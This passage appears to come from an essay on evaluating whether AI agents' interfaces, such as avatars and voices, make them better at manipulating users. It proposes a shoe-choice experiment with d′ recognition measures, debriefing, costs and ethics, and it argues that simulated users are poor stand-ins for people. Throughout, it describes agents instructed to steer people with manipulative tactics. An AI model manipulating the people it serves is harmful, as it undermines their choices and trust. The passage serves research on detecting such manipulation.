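The model is therefore a reason for researchers to keep transcripts and compare them across cells. They could measure how long the replies are, how much people disclose and how often the agent uses each manipulative tactic. If the avatar changes people's choices but not the transcripts, its appearance or voice probably matters. If both change, the words may explain part of the effect, but the experiment cannot show how much.

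### Measuring recognition

Questions about recognition should come after participants have picked a shoe, so that the questions cannot influence the choice. The first could be open, such as what the agent's goal seemed to be. The second would ask whether the agent tried to steer the participant toward a particular shoe, with "not sure" as a possible answer, and the third would ask which shoe. "Steer" is a better word than "bias", which was ambiguous in the e-book study.

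People in the neutral cells, whom nobody tried to manipulate, answer the same questions. A "yes" counts as a hit if the person faced manipulation and as a false alarm if they did not. Signal detection theory uses the rates of both to separate people's ability to detect manipulation from their general tendency to say yes. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) used it to check whether training had helped analysts spot AI-generated images or had just made them call more images fake.

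The measure of ability is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means that people cannot tell manipulation from neutral advice at all. Suppose that 40 percent of people say yes after manipulation in text, and 15 percent say yes after neutral advice in text (these figures are also invented):

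d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.15) = −0.253 − (−1.036) = 0.78

Now suppose that with the avatar the hit and false-alarm rates are 55 and 26 percent. Hits have risen by 15 points, but d′ is 0.126 − (−0.643) = 0.77, almost the same as in text. The avatar has made people more suspicious of honest and manipulative agents alike, without making them better at telling the two apart. With 690 people per cell, the experiment could reliably detect a difference in d′ of about 0.3.

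Each participant gives only one answer in this design, so d′ describes a group rather than a person. Researchers could get many answers from each person by letting them flag individual messages, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues did in the AI Watchdog experiment, where 10 of 28 messages were meant to be manipulative. But 80 percent of their participants flagged no manipulative messages, which leaves little to analyze.

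A hit rate of zero also has no z-value. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, used a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of opportunities. With this correction, someone who never flagged anything in the AI Watchdog experiment would have a hit rate of 0.5 / 11 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 / 19. Their d′ would be about 0.25, even though they had noticed nothing. Using equal numbers of manipulative and helpful messages would avoid this.

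Within each interface, researchers should also compare the choices of people who recognized the manipulation with those of people who did not. If people who recognize it in text mostly avoid the target, but people who recognize it in the avatar choose the target anyway, the avatar may be weakening resistance without hiding the manipulation. This comparison is only suggestive, because participants were not randomly assigned to notice the manipulation.

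### Second thoughts

A choice is less worrying if people stand by it after learning how the agent influenced them. After asking the questions about recognition, the researchers would tell participants which shoe was the target and what instructions the agent had, then let them switch shoes for free. A free switch is a better test than an offer of money, which people may take because they need it. Salvi and colleagues lowered their offer to $1 because almost everyone in their pilot gave up their book for $2.

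The researchers should then recalculate the interaction using the share of all participants in each cell who still have the target. Comparing only participants who originally picked the target would be misleading, because those who picked it under pressure may differ from those who picked it unprompted.

Regret may also take time to appear. Before the debriefing, participants could rate how sure they are that they chose well, and a month later say whether they would choose the same shoe again. If half don't reply, as happened over two months in the beluga study, about 345 remain in each cell. The smallest interaction the researchers could reliably detect would then rise from 10 points to about 14.

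### Cost, ethics and too many interfaces

The cost is modest for a large developer. Salvi and colleagues paid participants $2 for about 11 minutes. At that rate, 2,760 people would cost about $5,500, and 55 pairs of shoes at $100 each would add another $5,500. Recruitment fees and the avatar service would cost extra, and building a good avatar could easily cost more than paying the participants. A developer could keep testing each new model in text and repeat the full experiment only when it launches a new interface or changes the model substantially.

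Researchers can test several interface features in one experiment, because every participant can contribute to several comparisons. This answers a more serious practical objection, that there are too many interfaces to test because voices, faces, names and roles can be combined in thousands of ways. If researchers vary the voice and the face independently, with 345 people in each of eight cells, the same 2,760 participants are enough to test whether each feature changes the effect of manipulation by 10 points on average.

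However, the researchers would again need four times as many people, or about 11,000, to find out whether a face makes manipulation more effective only when it comes with a voice. It makes sense to start with the features that users will encounter. Other studies have varied an avatar within one app. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), for example, people used a chatbot with no avatar, a ready-made animal or a character they had described themselves.

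The evaluation would also deliberately manipulate about 1,380 people. Researchers can limit the harm by keeping the stakes low, making sure all five shoes are decent, and recruiting only people who have agreed to take part in studies involving deception, as Salvi and colleagues did. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the Google DeepMind study. Because of these precautions, the experiment cannot show how an avatar affects children or people in distress, who are rightly excluded, and its findings about choosing shoes may not apply to higher-stakes decisions such as taking out a loan.

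### Why simulated users are not enough

Language models that simulate users are poor substitutes for people in a test of persuasion, because they are too easy to interest. They are common in tests of AI agents, and they do cost less than people and cannot be harmed in the same way.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service that used an AI sales agent. A model playing the customer read a real conversation up to a certain point and wrote the next message. Another model then classified both this message and the real one. Among customers who ended up not buying, 25.1 percent of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of the simulated ones. For example, where a real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered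 buying 75 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for real customers.

Telling the model that it could lose interest made it resist more overall, but it then also resisted when playing customers who had gone on to buy. Simulated users also gave different results from real people in the Google DeepMind study, where Akbulut and colleagues found higher rates of manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in four countries on shopping tasks and found that simulation overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones.

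Evidence on manipulative web pages is more mixed. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), manipulative designs worked on people about a third of the time and on AI agents more than 70 percent of the time. In *SusBench*, Guo (2025) found that people and agents were vulnerable to the same three kinds of design, including preselected options, and suggested that agents might stand in for people. But people and agents may fail for different reasons. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang and Chen (2025) attribute people's mistakes to mental shortcuts and habit, and agents' mistakes to blind spots in how they carry out a task.

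These differences matter most for an interface test, because a simulated user that reads a transcript does not see the avatar or have to listen, think and answer at the same time. Describing the avatar in the prompt would not help much. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that experiments on simulated users can amount to observational studies, because changing the treatment may also change other things. For example, if the prompt describes a cartoon avatar, the model might also simulate a younger customer. Simulated users are still useful for finding faults in the agent's instructions before real people take part.

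### Who should test what

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that tests should resemble the settings in which people will use the system. But they regard the model's behavior as the main thing to evaluate before release, which lends some support to the view that developers should test models and leave interfaces to the companies that deploy them in products. Another reason for this view is that a developer cannot foresee every toy or shopping assistant that will use its model.

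The division does not apply when the developer also makes the product. OpenAI released a new voice system, GPT-Live, in July 2026, and xAI's Grok app has offered conversations with animated 3D characters since July 2025. These companies know which interfaces their users will see and can test them directly.

For other products, the company that adds the face, voice or role should test it, since nobody else may know about it in time. A small toy maker may not be able to recruit the 2,760 people needed for the full design, but it can compare its product with a version that has neutral instructions, which takes about 690 people to detect a difference of 10 points. This comparison tests whether the product steers people, but not whether the interface is responsible. If the model's developer has published an interaction effect for a similar avatar, the toy maker also has some idea of whether the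 model's text results apply to its product.

### What to report about the interface

Developers usually name the model they tested, but the same model can have many interfaces. For the shoe experiment, a complete account would state:

- whether people typed or spoke, and how long and how fast the agent's replies were
- what people saw and heard, including the avatar's appearance and movement, its voice, its name and the role it claimed to have
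- what people knew beforehand about who ran the agent and what it wanted, including any labels or warnings
- what the comparison group saw, and whether it used the same interface
- the versions of the model and the voice service, and the dates of the test, because updates can change how an agent sounds and behaves
- the interaction and its confidence interval or, if the developer tested only one interface, a statement that the results apply to that interface
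- which interfaces the company offers to the public but did not test

A developer that tests its model in a text window but sells it as a talking companion would have to disclose the difference in the last item.
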